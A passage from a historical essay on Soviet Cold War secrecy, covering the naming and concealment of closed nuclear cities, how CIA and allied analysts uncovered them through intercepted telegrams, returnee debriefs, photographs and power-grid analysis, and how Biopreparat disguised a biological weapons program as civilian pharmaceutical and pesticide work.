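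The cities also had proper names. Siddiqi cites a decree of 17 March 1954 that created five of them, including Ozersk and Seversk, under their present names. Reut (2014), in *The Double Name Use in Siberia Closed Cities in 1950*, traces the use of double names in the Siberian cities until the early 1990s. A city could be legally established but absent from maps and known to outsiders by another town's name.

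Siddiqi argues that the closed cities took their isolation and evasive language from the labor camps. He cites, among other documents, an April 1948 order in Ozersk's archive that changed how people addressed private and official mail, and a May 1948 Interior Ministry order that gave "conventional" names to its special camps. The dates fit his argument, but they would fit just as well if the same security officials had applied one habit to both the cities and the camps.

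Fences and restricted zones kept outsiders from learning more. Sarov's restricted area covered 232 square kilometers inside a double fence, and in 1947 the government assigned 1,400 guards to it. Within each city's restricted area, the laboratories and plants had their own double or triple fences. Outside the restricted area was a special zone where residents needed permits and nonresidents could not stay overnight, hunt, or pick mushrooms and berries. Villagers there must have known that something was nearby, but the zone kept them, and anyone who might question them, too far away to see what it was.

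The ministry also worked in places shown on public maps. It enriched uranium in the open city of Angarsk and had institutes in Moscow and other large cities. At those sites it could hide only the purpose and details of the work.

### What residents and workers could say

New residents of a closed city signed a pledge not to disclose information about the city or its nuclear plant. The pledge also covered the names of nearby towns, rivers and lakes and the routes to the city. These facts were not military secrets, but someone who knew a river's name and had a description of a train journey might be able to find the city.

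Censors read all letters, and residents could not make personal telephone calls outside the city. At first people could leave only on business, with rare exceptions for medical treatment or a family emergency. By 1954 plant directors could approve vacations elsewhere, but workers who agreed to stay in the city for theirs received a bonus of half a month's salary. In 1957 all residents got passes that let them leave for a day whenever they wanted.

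Children had to keep the secret too. Gateway to Russia quotes Nadezhda Kutepova, who spent her summer holidays at her grandmother's in the 1970s and 1980s. Her parents told her never to say where she was from and to get away quickly if anyone asked.

The people who built the cities were harder to control because most of them eventually left. In late 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were working at Ozersk and about 10,000 at Sarov. The police avoided sending prisoners who were due for release within three years. After construction finished, the prisoners served out their sentences at the remote Vorkuta camps, and on their release the authorities sent them to the far north and Central Asia. Some could not return to central Russia until 1955. Soldiers who had worked on the sites signed 25-year nondisclosure agreements.

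Code names protected the work inside the plants. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, natural uranium was called lead, tar, phosphorus, bismuth, titanium, A-9 or BR-10, among other names. Highly enriched uranium was called "kremnil-1" or "moist kremnil". Different plants used different names, and officials changed them periodically, so a name learned at one plant might not have the same meaning at another plant or a year later.

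"A-9" was plainly a code, but a spy who stole a delivery note for "lead" might have ignored it. Both names hid what a plant was handling, but neither helped to hide the plant itself.

Workers also knew little about how much their plant produced, even if they knew its purpose. Output figures mattered because a foreign government could use them to estimate how many bombs the Soviet Union could build. Mikhail Gladyshev, who headed the plutonium purification shop at Mayak, remembered putting plutonium paste in a box and passing it to the next plant without knowing how much was in it. Later, when he was chief engineer, only the director knew the production plan, and staff prepared each document in a single copy. Gladyshev thought the secrecy "bordered on insanity" and often threatened workers' safety.

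The plants also worked with the KGB on cover stories, which Soviet officials called legends, to conceal their true missions. The KGB had a Department K in Moscow and "K" units in the regions for counterintelligence at nuclear sites. Bukharin does not reproduce any of the legends, so it is hard to tell how detailed they were or who heard them. They were useful mainly where people already knew that a site existed.

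### The civilian reactors

The Soviet Union had a real civilian nuclear power program to publicize. In June 1954 a plant at Obninsk, near Moscow, became the world's first nuclear power plant connected to an electricity grid. Guth, Luescher and Richers (2018) say its output was negligible but it brought the Soviet state enormous publicity. *Nuclear Energy and Soviet Life* describes how popular science journals such as *Nauka i Zhizn* (Science and Life) presented such successes to Soviet readers.

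The civilian work was more than a front for weapons. Reviewing Schmid's book *Producing Power*, the historian Wellerstein describes two professional cultures that formed around nuclear technology. The *atomshchiki* were physicists, engineers and designers who worked for Minsredmash, and the *energetiki* were planners and operators who ran real power stations and managed power generation of every kind.

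The State Committee for the Utilization of Atomic Energy controlled individual atomic power stations. Unlike the ministry's name, the committee's name described its work plainly. Such a committee could discuss reactors in public without having to mention warheads.

In September 1958, at a United Nations conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy, the Soviet delegation presented a weapons plant as a power station. It announced that an atomic power station had just opened "somewhere in Siberia" and showed a film and an exhibit about it. When an American scientist asked where the reactor was, the delegation did not answer, blaming translation difficulties.

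In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt recounts how he and his CIA colleagues identified the Siberian Atomic Power Station as a reactor north of Tomsk. Cochran and Norris likewise place it in the nuclear combine at Tomsk-7. The delegation had described units that would each generate 100 megawatts of electricity at 22 percent efficiency. CIA analysts compared the film with technical drawings of Soviet turbines and calculated an efficiency of about 14 percent.

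They also concluded that the reactor could run in two ways. If the cooling water circulated back through it, the reactor would produce 700 megawatts of heat, of which 100 became electricity. If operators discharged the hot water instead, they could raise the heat output to 1,700 megawatts but would still generate only 100 megawatts of electricity. Because the higher output would make much more plutonium, Lowenhaupt concluded that electricity was a by-product.

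The delegation disclosed the reactor's existence and its civilian use, but withheld its location and did not mention the plutonium. This cover was easier to defend than a complete fiction because the power station was real and its turbines worked. However, the film also gave foreign engineers a close look at a plutonium reactor.

Military and civilian uses were difficult to separate even after the Cold War. In 1999 three of the country's thirteen graphite plutonium reactors were still running, mainly to supply local people with heat and electricity. The ministry's old name had gone by then. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 the government created a Ministry of Atomic Energy, and in 1989 it merged this with Minsredmash, which made the bombs, to form the Ministry of Atomic Energy and Industry.

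## How did foreign analysts find out what the numbers and names stood for?

Western analysts seldom learned from a single document what a secret Soviet site did. They had to connect its number or name to a place, and the place to a kind of work, and usually found the two connections in different sources.

Some of the earliest information came from German intelligence, which had reported on numbered factories in the 1930s and during the war. Cooper and colleagues trace much of what Western publications later printed about Soviet military technology to these reports. The evacuation of 1941 had made many of the details outdated. German Army intelligence also read unencrypted Soviet telegrams, and from 1942 to 1945 it used them to write regular summaries of the Soviet economy. American naval codebreakers translated many of these summaries in 1949, according to *Candle in the Dark* (Davis 2017),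 a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA). By then the Americans and the British were reading such telegrams themselves.

### Telegrams in plain Russian

The Soviet civil telegraph network used secure landlines between major cities, but in most of Siberia, Central Asia and the far north it depended on shortwave radio, which foreign stations could pick up thousands of kilometers away. There were too few landlines for the new industry in the Urals and farther east, so weapons plants there sent many of their orders, complaints and production reports by radio in unencrypted Russian. Soviet rules restricted what a telegram could mention, but officials didn't always follow them.

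A British unit was working on this traffic by 1946. The US Army set up a permanent group of six people in November 1947, and expanded the group quickly after losing access to enciphered Soviet military messages in 1948. American stations collected about 100,000 telegrams a month in late 1947 and about 1.3 million at the peak in 1952.

Most telegrams revealed little on their own. The British sorted them by ministry and worked out which plants belonged to each ministry and who supplied whom, and the Americans adopted this method. If a plant's name did not describe its products, analysts inferred them from the raw materials it received and the organizations it dealt with. A number gave a plant little protection, because an analyst could file telegrams under the number and track it across them before he knew what it stood for.

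American intelligence had already tried to follow supplies in occupied Germany, where factories made calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. In an article that the CIA has released, one participant recalls asking how much calcium the Germans would produce, to what specifications, and where they would ship it. He also asked how much ordinary German industry used, since only the remainder could point to a Soviet atomic program.

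Analysts also learned from the way the telegraph and banking systems kept track of their customers. A US Navy study compared the two- and three-digit codes in telegram serial numbers with the addresses of telegraph offices, which helped to locate government organizations. The Army's group issued a report on the defense industry's account numbers at Gosbank, the state bank. Gosbank accounts, which had also made it hard to hide the labor camps from suppliers, helped analysts identify weapons plants.

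At Arlington Hall in Virginia, about 35 workers called scanners read incoming telegrams, many of them as holes in paper tape, and checked them against a list of up to 3,000 key terms. They kept about a fifth and sent the rest to be burned. According to Davis, virtually all of the clerical staff who did this were African Americans, whom the agency restricted to low-paid, repetitive jobs. William Jones, who took a Russian course on his own initiative to become a scanner, remembered the risk of throwing a message away: "If there was anything good in there, it was lost." Fewer than three in a thousand telegrams became published translations, although analysts used others in their studies.

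The telegrams covered central Russia poorly because it had good landlines. Reports usually appeared weeks or months after interception, and sometimes more than a year after. A 1952 American review, the Brownell Report, acknowledged that analysts were estimating the capacity of whole industries from occasional fragments about shipments, but judged the telegrams "better than anything else now available" as a guide to Soviet economic strength.

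The Soviet government learned of the operation early. William Weisband, a linguist in the Army's group, was working for Soviet intelligence. According to a 1948 KGB memo, he revealed that the Americans had obtained important data on Soviet atomic work. The KGB took defensive measures, but the volume of telegrams kept growing for another four years because distant plants still had to communicate with Moscow and many had no landline. The volume then fell to about 300,000 a month by 1956. Davis attributes the loss of useful information partly to the ordinary modernization of Soviet communications.

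### People who had been inside

After the war, German and Austrian scientists worked on the Soviet nuclear program. Some were prisoners, some were volunteers, and Soviet teams had deported many others from Germany. Officials in Moscow knew that most would eventually go home, where Western intelligence could question them. According to Bukharin, the officials gathered the scientists at a few sites, such as a laboratory at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, kept them away from work directly related to weapons, and made them wait two years before sending them home.

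*CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) describes Operation DRAGON, which the British and Americans began in the late 1940s to prepare for the scientists' return. The program identified the scientists, tried to find out when they would leave the Soviet Union, and encouraged those who went to East Germany to defect. Most of the scientists came back in 1954 and 1955. Their information was already a few years old, but they could describe buildings, colleagues and lines of research that did not appear in any telegram.

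What the Germans knew could also help analysts interpret Soviet publications. Those at a nuclear institute in Obninsk, code-named Malojaroslavets-10, had worked on cooling reactors with liquid metal, but Soviet officials had not let them learn the results. In 1955 Soviet scientists presented research on this subject at an international conference without saying where they had done it. CIA analysts noticed that the methods and conditions matched what the Germans had described, so they could attribute the findings to the secret institute.

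In the same 1957 CIA report, analysts identified the body that took over the Obninsk institute in 1950 as the "First Chief Directorate", another translation of First Main Directorate. The intercepted telegrams also contained material about the directorate. It is less clear when Western analysts first linked the name of its successor, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, to nuclear weapons, and neither Bukharin nor Davis gives a date.

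Some returnees could explain exactly what a number stood for. CIA's *Site Layout of Institute 49, Leningrad* (1953) draws on a source who was evidently one of the institute's German specialists and left Leningrad that February. He placed the institute on Hospital Street, said it belonged to the Ministry of Shipbuilding, named its director as Charin, and put its staff at about three thousand. The report's sketch has 37 numbered points, including the foundry, the main workshop and a nearby cinema. An analyst who came across "NII-49" in a telegram could use the report to identify the institute's address and ministry.

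The source knew much less about the institute's administration. An institute bus took the Germans directly to the building where they worked, and messengers carried the most secret papers to and from the First department. *Soviet Science and Technology*, a paper written by NSA employee Sinkov at the National War College in 1954–55, described the same limitation among defectors, most of whom had held lower-level jobs.

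Workers could still report useful things about an ordinary factory. The CIA's *Military and Industrial Installations in and Near Moscow* (1962) describes the Lyubertsy agricultural machinery plant, where about 8,000 people made harvesters, plows and other farm equipment. Two secret shops, foundry no. 14 and machine shop no. 16, made grenades for mortars under a colonel and a lieutenant colonel. Guards checked who entered these shops, but the plant as a whole had no special protection.

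The same collection describes factory no. 492, which belonged to the aviation ministry until 1957. Despite its number, its listed products were pneumatic hammers, drills, shears and screwdrivers.

Few people knew of the jet-engine factory in the woods at Yauza, on the edge of Moscow, but its early-morning engine tests woke patients at a tuberculosis institute about a kilometer away. Foreign medical delegations often visited the institute.

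Witnesses were less reliable when they tried to explain what they had seen. In 1949 a man repatriated from the Soviet Union described a rumored atomic plant at Chirchik, near Tashkent, with six large brick buildings behind an electrified fence thirty feet high. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the plant made heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. The rumor was therefore partly right, and his description of the site may well have been accurate.

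In mid-1957 a CIA informant saw the plutonium plant at Krasnoyarsk-26, which was built underground to hide it from aircraft. He reported eight watchtowers, sweating workers who went to the buffet for milk, and tremendous heat rising from an elevator shaft. Some people there were convinced it was an atomic plant, but the rules forbade the guards even to speculate about it. The CIA therefore had a description of the plant before it began making plutonium in 1958.

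Western governments also had spies among Soviet officials, including Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who supplied some nuclear information before the KGB caught him. But the KGB made it very difficult to send agents into the Soviet Union, which encouraged the CIA to rely on methods that didn't require anyone there.

### What the censors let through

The Soviet Union was training thousands of engineers, so it needed scientific journals even under censorship. Sinkov rated research papers highly as evidence of the quality of Soviet scientists and the equipment they had. He was more cautious about economic statistics, which officials often gave only as percentage changes and sometimes took from plans instead of actual output.

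Analysts could also use published facts to rule things out. In a 1958 study of Soviet nuclear power, the CIA concluded that no large heavy-water power plant was coming soon. It knew of two plants that could together make about 100 tons of heavy water a year, and a Soviet atomic energy journal had described power reactors that needed 100 to 250 tons each. One such reactor would have used the country's entire production for one to two and a half years.

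The best-documented example of this kind of work began in August 1958, when Charles Reeves of the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division found a picture of the control room for the Urals electricity network in *Ogonek*, a popular illustrated weekly. Reeves had previously run the equivalent room for Boston. *The Decryption of a Picture*, by his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt, describes how Reeves used the photograph to estimate the electricity supply of three secret nuclear sites.

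The CIA cared about electricity because enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion takes enormous amounts of it. A diffusion plant pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. A given plant's output rises in proportion to the power it uses. The agency's economists tried to estimate the power used by nuclear sites by subtracting ordinary consumption from total generation, while Reeves tried to trace the power lines to the sites.

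A board on the control room wall showed power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had hidden the names and meters, and the photograph showed only part of the board. Reeves didn't know what the symbols meant, which direction was north, or whether the board covered the whole region.

His first firm identification was a long panel in one corner, which had the same arrangement of lines as a hydroelectric station near Perm that he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. Published reports described two 220-kilovolt lines from that station to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could follow them across the board and identify the substation. From there another line led to the South Urals power station. Its panel had eight dots where he expected generators, and British visitors had counted eight generators there in 1957. At another station, the visitors had counted five, and the board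 also showed five.

Some identifications depended on distances. The Soviet press had reported a power line from Nizhnyaya Tura, in the north, to Sverdlovsk, but Reeves could not find it entering the city on the board. A book published in late 1958 for the fortieth anniversary of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first such line as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the diffusion plant, well short of Sverdlovsk.

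Photographs from American reconnaissance balloons showed the clearings that power lines made through the forest, and Reeves used the width of one clearing to judge how many lines it contained. One balloon, recovered from the water off Iceland, had photographed a line that bypassed the industrial city of Nizhny Tagil. Reeves concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed only to supply the diffusion plant and an unidentified nuclear complex nearby. He also found a copy of the *Ogonek* photograph that was cropped slightly less at the top, and inferred from it that there was another substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk.

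By his own count, Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, eleven from returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. Lowenhaupt thought this count might be too low.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the diffusion plant received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, about half as much as the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. He estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, for the plutonium site at Kyshtym, and up to 100 megawatts for the complex at Nizhnyaya Tura.

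A U-2, the high-altitude American spy plane, photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura that July. From the pictures, the CIA judged that his figure for the diffusion plant was about 10 percent too high, which suggests a true figure of roughly 900 megawatts. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so the flight could not check his estimate for that site. The CIA's figure for the diffusion plant was also an estimate, based on photographs of electrical equipment, but the two very different methods had given similar results.

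The censors had hidden the names in the photograph, but Reeves mostly needed the connections between the panels. Most of his other sources looked harmless on their own. An editor who printed the length of a power line in an anniversary book had no reason to think it would lead the CIA to an enrichment plant.

### Why power did not give the output

To turn electricity into uranium, an analyst also had to know how efficient the plant was. Let *P* be its power supply, *t* the time it runs, and *k* the electricity it needs to make one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. Its output is then

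*M* = *P* × *t* / *k*.

A plant that draws 1,000 megawatts for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst knows only that *k* is between 500,000 and 1,000,000 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The plant could then be making anywhere from 8.8 to 17.5 metric tons a year.

Reeves's 15 percent margin on power matters less than the uncertainty in *k*. If *k* were known to be 500,000, the margin would give a range of 14.9 to 20.1 tons. Even if power had been measured perfectly, the uncertainty in *k* would have made the highest estimate twice the lowest. With both uncertain, the range is 7.4 to 20.1 tons, a factor of 2.7.

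American analysts had a similar problem. Bukharin quotes two National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the formal joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies. In February 1954 the agencies had "only meager evidence" on Soviet isotope separation and called the lack of information about its capacity one of the most serious gaps. By 1965 they had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants, from overhead photographs and studies of the electricity grid. They were still very uncertain about the plants' efficiency, and therefore about how much uranium the plants could make.

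Foreign analysts would have needed detailed knowledge of the plants' barriers, pumps and operation. Cameras could not provide it, and the German scientists had left the Soviet program years earlier.

### Photographs and fallout

Aircraft and satellites were much better at showing where nuclear sites were and how big they had become. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls choosing nuclear targets for the U-2 flights of late August 1957. His main target was a secret atomic city in Siberia, which the Americans knew by its postal label, "the Post Box, Tomsk".

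Analysts often called a site by the name of a nearby place. The CIA referred to Ozersk as Kyshtym, Novouralsk as Verkh-Neyvinsk, Lesnoy as Nizhnyaya Tura and Zheleznogorsk as Dodonovo. Analysts could follow construction at a site for years without knowing what the Soviet government called it.

CORONA, the first American photographic satellite program, later covered the same sites without sending a pilot over Soviet territory. One image from May 1970 shows the enrichment plant at Zelenogorsk, a closed city that Soviet maps omitted.

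When the Soviet Union exploded a weapon above ground, the wind carried radioactive debris out of the country, and American aircraft and ground stations collected it. By comparing the debris with the results of American tests, scientists at the US national laboratories could work out the weapon's materials, explosive force and efficiency, and narrow down its possible designs. They could not tell from the debris which numbered plant had made the weapon.

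The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, came nearly three years earlier than American experts had predicted, but an American unit detected it from the debris. The unit was so secret that hardly anyone knew its purpose, yet Soviet spies in the British Embassy learned how it had detected the test, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

The 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet atmospheric tests cut off most of this evidence. In 1965 the US agencies admitted that their estimates of Soviet weapon technology were still based almost entirely on tests up to 1962. Underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive gas that American analysts could study, but Soviet engineers reduced the leaks until this was no longer possible.

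Soviet officials took other countermeasures. Workers at a test site handled nuclear devices under a tent. Nuclear plants communicated with Moscow mainly by landline and microwave, which were harder to intercept than shortwave radio, and couriers carried warhead production figures by hand. In 1973 the government founded a State Technical Commission to organize its defenses against technical espionage.

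### The centrifuge secret

The Soviet Union kept its most valuable enrichment secret, the gas centrifuge, at a site the Americans had already found. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier molecules move toward the wall. It uses far less electricity than diffusion for the same output.

Bukharin dates the start of a pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk to 1957. The first part of a much larger industrial plant was running by 1962, and the whole plant by 1964. The CIA called the site Verkh-Neyvinsk, so the pilot plant was already working when Reeves estimated the site's electricity supply and when the U-2 photographed it in 1959.

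In July 1964 the US agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that significant production by centrifuge was "unlikely", because the Soviet Union had such a large gaseous diffusion complex that it probably was not relying on another method. The diffusion plants did exist, and the Americans had a fair idea of their power supply. But a country with a large diffusion complex might still build centrifuges to save electricity or replace old equipment, as the Soviet Union was doing.

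Centrifuges also made electricity use a less reliable clue. Reeves had been able to find the diffusion plant from power lines because diffusion used so much electricity. An analyst who assumed the same ratio of power to uranium at a centrifuge site would have underestimated its output. Nothing in the NIE's quoted reasoning suggests that the agencies allowed for this.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge project, returned to the West and patented a centrifuge design there. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, considered the design a Soviet invention and called the patents plagiarism. Soviet nuclear officials decided not to protest, because doing so would have revealed their interest in centrifuges. They hoped foreigners would keep believing that the Soviet Union was using the inefficient diffusion method.

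They also gave up any foreign patents of their own. Another participant in the program later complained of enormous economic damage and lost morale, but Bukharin does not estimate what the patents might have earned. Sinev described the silence as a sacrifice made to conceal the industrial use of centrifuges for more than 30 years. Both men had worked on the project and had reason to resent Zippe's claim, so they give only one side of the dispute over who invented what.

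### How long the nuclear covers held

By 1965, when the oldest closed nuclear cities were 19 years old, US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced plutonium or enriched uranium for weapons, according to Bukharin. It had also identified the warhead design center at Sarov, the assembly plants at Lesnoy and Trekhgorny, a component plant at Zarechny and some uranium-processing sites.

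The Americans often found a site well before they understood it. The dates in the table come from Bukharin, Lowenhaupt and Burr, and "by" before a date means that analysts may have known earlier.

| Site | Founded or started | Americans knew of the site | Americans knew its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesnoy: enriched uranium, then warhead assembly | 1947 | by 1958 | by 1965 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26: plutonium | 1950 | by 1957 | by 1965 |
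| Weapons store near Mozhaysk | unknown | by 1956 | by 1961 |
| Novouralsk: centrifuges | 1957 | by 1958, as a diffusion plant | after July 1964 |

Lesnoy's fences and guards made its importance obvious. By 1958 Lowenhaupt and Reeves knew it as an unidentified atomic complex in a tightly closed area, but analysts needed the U-2 photographs and further work to learn that it handled finished weapons. In 1956 a U-2 photographed construction at a heavily guarded site near Mozhaysk, west of Moscow. By 1961 CIA photo analysts had concluded that the site was a nuclear weapons store.

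Plants that made the non-nuclear parts of warheads were harder to find. They had no reactors and did not need the huge power supply of an enrichment plant, and several were in large cities with many other factories. Bukharin suggests that the CIA may not have known in the 1960s about the component factories and research institutes in Moscow, Yekaterinburg, Novosibirsk and Nizhny Novgorod, though the agency may have known more than its declassified estimates show.

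## How did Biopreparat pass as a civilian pharmaceutical organization?

Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat in several steps, and sources disagree about which one was its founding. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, starts with a top secret edict of 1971 that made military biotechnology a high priority and called for the new organization. Alibek and Handelman (1999), in *Biohazard*, date it to a secret decree of 1973 by Leonid Brezhnev, the party's general secretary, and FAS gives the same year. The historian Anthony Rimmington dates it to 24 April 1974, when the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry (Glavmikrobioprom), a civilian agency, issued the order creating it. These dates may all be right if the party leadership made the decision and the civilian agency later did the paperwork. The two later dates fall after the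 Soviet Union signed the BWC but before the convention entered into force.

Ken Alibek, the best-known insider to describe the cover, was an army doctor who joined Biopreparat in 1975. He became its first deputy chief in 1988 and moved to the United States in 1992.

### Why the army needed civilians

The army had run a biological weapons program since 1928, but the new program was supposed to use genetic engineering, which few Soviet scientists understood. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin and Khrushchev supported, had driven genetics out of Soviet teaching and research. Some directors of physics and chemistry institutes protected geneticists by hiring them under false pretenses. Zilinskas notes that the Institute of Molecular Genetics grew out of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy. None of the defense ministries worked in modern biotechnology, so the army had to look for expertise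 in civilian science.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist in the Academy of Sciences, persuaded Brezhnev and the generals to pay for the program. He reportedly told colleagues that the Central Committee would never fund ten drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. But several former weapons scientists told him and Milton Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and wanted influence and money for the scientists he favored. If they were right, weapons were partly a pretext for rebuilding Soviet biology.

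American deception probably mattered less. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and senior scientists that the false hints of a secret American program did not affect the decision to violate the convention.

Biopreparat officially belonged to Glavmikrobioprom, but according to FAS, the Ministry of Defense funded it and a lieutenant general headed it. Zilinskas explains in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (2006) that Biopreparat's institutes followed the directives of the ministry's 15th Directorate, which ran the biological weapons program and had its own cover address, Post Office Box A-1968.

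According to Alibek, a special department of the state planning agency, led by a high-ranking general, handled Biopreparat's budget because officials considered it too secret for the civilians who dealt with the rest of the economy. He says the Military-Industrial Commission issued a five-year plan with nearly 300 projects, and that Biopreparat's managers called the Ministry of Defense "the Customer". He puts spending on biological weapons in 1990 at close to a billion dollars, of which he could authorize about 200 million.

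### What outsiders could see

The Soviet Union really was building a civilian microbiological industry, so Glavmikrobioprom was a believable parent for Biopreparat, and a new institute full of microbiologists needed little explanation. Kutsenogii's *Operedivshii svoe vremya* ("Ahead of Its Time"), an interview with the general director of a biological products plant at Berdsk in Siberia, dates the plant to 1955 and calls it one of the first in the program to build that industry. In 1974 the government also issued an edict on using biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

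The institutes had ordinary scientific names. Zilinskas lists four of them among the main facilities for offensive work, and Alibek and Handelman describe their tasks:

| Place | Open name | Weapons task |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk, near Moscow | Institute of Applied Microbiology | Genetic engineering of bacteria |
| Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk | Institute of Molecular Biology, "Vektor" | Viruses |
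| Leningrad | Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations | Production techniques and equipment |
| Lyubuchany, near Moscow | Institute of Immunology | Bacteria that resist antibiotics |

These names were accurate, since the staff at Obolensk did work on applied microbiology and those at Koltsovo on molecular biology. An outsider could also check these names, unlike "medium machine building". If he asked an employee about immunology, he could get a competent answer.

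The headquarters had a vaguer official name, the Main Directorate of the Council of Soviet Ministers. About 150 people worked there, in the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff's former home, a yellow brick mansion on a narrow Moscow street. A car with American diplomatic plates once stopped opposite, and several people got out, looked at the fence and drove away. The KGB commander of the building told Alibek there was nothing to worry about but tightened security for weeks.

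Army officers filled many of the important posts, so the organization had to hide their ranks. Alibek was a colonel by 1988 but never wore his uniform. He carried two versions of the internal passport required of every Soviet citizen, one showing his military rank and the other identifying him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat. His superior, Yury Kalinin, was both a major general and a deputy minister in the Ministry of Medical and Microbiological Industry.

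### Omutninsk, from pesticides to weapons

The cover for Biopreparat's site at Omutninsk, in the forests of western Russia, was the production of pesticides and other farm chemicals. The site's formal name was the East European Scientific Branch of the Institute of Applied Biochemistry. It appeared on its organizational charts as the Omutninsk Scientific and Production Base and in coded cables as post box number B-8389.

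Alibek and Handelman describe a compound of about thirty weathered brick buildings, including dormitories, laboratories and schools, where more than ten thousand people lived and worked. Alibek thought it could have passed for any of the self-contained factory settlements in remote parts of the country. A concrete wall and an electric fence surrounded the working area, but trucks came and went every day, children played in the compound, and the guards at the gate wore civilian clothes. On his first night, Alibek learned that civilian clothes were the rule when his new commander reprimanded him for arriving in uniform.

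Hardly anyone in the nearby town seemed curious. A local metal plant made parts for rifles and artillery, so people there were used to military work.

The pesticide business was real. A plant on the site had been making biological pesticides since the 1960s, and the 15th Directorate expanded it to serve as a reserve weapons plant in wartime. When Alibek arrived in 1975, Biopreparat was adding a complex for weapons production. Prisoners from a nearby labor camp built it under a secret contract with the Interior Ministry.

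That summer the site took in ten or fifteen newly commissioned officers, including doctors, engineers, chemists and biologists. They first learned laboratory work with harmless microbes and then helped in the pesticide plant, where the workers made them scrub floors and wash machines. The workers thought the officers were university graduates who had never done manual work, and did not know what the training was for. Biopreparat could practice for weapons production by making a legal product in a working factory, without arousing the workers' suspicion.

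Building 107, a pilot plant for weapons, was finished by about 1980. Its outer zone had offices, laboratories for harmless organisms and party banners urging staff to complete the five-year plan in four years. A person could spend a whole day there without learning what happened further inside.

The site also had to keep the people who knew its purpose. Four months into his training, Alibek tried to leave. He took a train to Kirov, five hours away, to post a letter that he hoped the KGB would not intercept. In it, he asked his father to write to the defense minister. The minister replied that the country could not spare Alibek from "very important work". Nobody in his group left the program.

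### Factories held ready for war

Omutninsk was part of a system of mobilization capacity, meaning civilian production lines kept ready to switch to weapons in wartime. The idea was older than Biopreparat. Rimmington traces the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk to government decrees of the late 1950s, under which officials hid wartime facilities inside new civilian factories. A military bureau founded in 1958 maintained these hidden facilities, and most of its key staff moved to Biopreparat in 1974, along with the two plants.

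Much of the equipment was dual-use. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can be used to make pesticides, vaccines or weapons. In 1976, Alibek and a colleague equipped a laboratory at Berdsk with American and Japanese fermenters, Czechoslovak reactors and French flasks. Most of the equipment came from the United States and Britain. Alibek doesn't explain how Biopreparat bought it, but a civilian organization would have found it easier than an army laboratory to order such machines abroad.

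Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight mobilization plants. Together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war with the United States. The plants were much easier to hide than a stockpile of that size, because their peacetime output could be entirely civilian. An outsider who sampled the tanks might have found only pesticide. To discover a plant's other purpose, he would have had to see the wartime plans or notice that the plant was larger or better sealed than its ordinary products required.

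The arrangement might also have been too slow for a country at war. Berdsk had served mainly as a reserve site for assembling and filling small bombs, and its staff knew how to run an assembly line but not how to build a laboratory. The imported equipment had been sitting in unopened boxes for months when Alibek and his colleague arrived, and they took another three or four months to get the laboratory running. Leitenberg's figure is the plants' capacity on paper, and nobody ever tested it with a full mobilization.

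### Who was told what

Like the nuclear plants, Biopreparat used legends, with KGB officers and managers giving different people different accounts of the same work. Zilinskas describes an elaborate system in which every secret activity had a peaceful or defensive explanation ready. For example, if an outsider learned that an institute was working with a dangerous virus, the legend was that it was developing a vaccine.

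The stories in the table come from Alibek and Handelman, except those told to the regional official and the anti-plague scientists, which come from Zilinskas.

| Audience | Story |
|---|---|
| Outsiders at Omutninsk | The site made pesticides and other farm chemicals |
| A regional official who asked about a local institute | Its research was defensive and therefore secret |
| Students whom Biopreparat wanted to recruit | The job was with a body attached to the Council of Ministers and concerned biological defense |
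| New officers at Omutninsk | They would do top secret research for defense, and the Americans were breaking the treaty |
| Scientists in the anti-plague service | Their own work was part of a defensive program |

The first cover story hid the existence of any secret work. The second was for people who could tell from the fences and guards that the work was secret, and it explained the secrecy as defensive research. This second story was convincing because the Soviet Union did have a defensive program, code-named Problem 5. Its main participant was the Health Ministry's anti-plague system, a network of institutes and field stations that dealt with dangerous infections. Problem 5 scientists were not told about the offensive program, except possibly some institute directors. Biopreparat's weapons scientists knew about Problem 5 because they used it as their cover story.

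The BWC permits defensive work, so a government with nothing to hide could have published at least some of it. Zilinskas finds it ironic that the Soviet literature almost never described any research as defense against biological weapons, although anti-plague scientists did publish some of their findings. This omission weakened the cover story, but it probably aroused little suspicion inside the Soviet Union, because the state kept so many harmless things secret.

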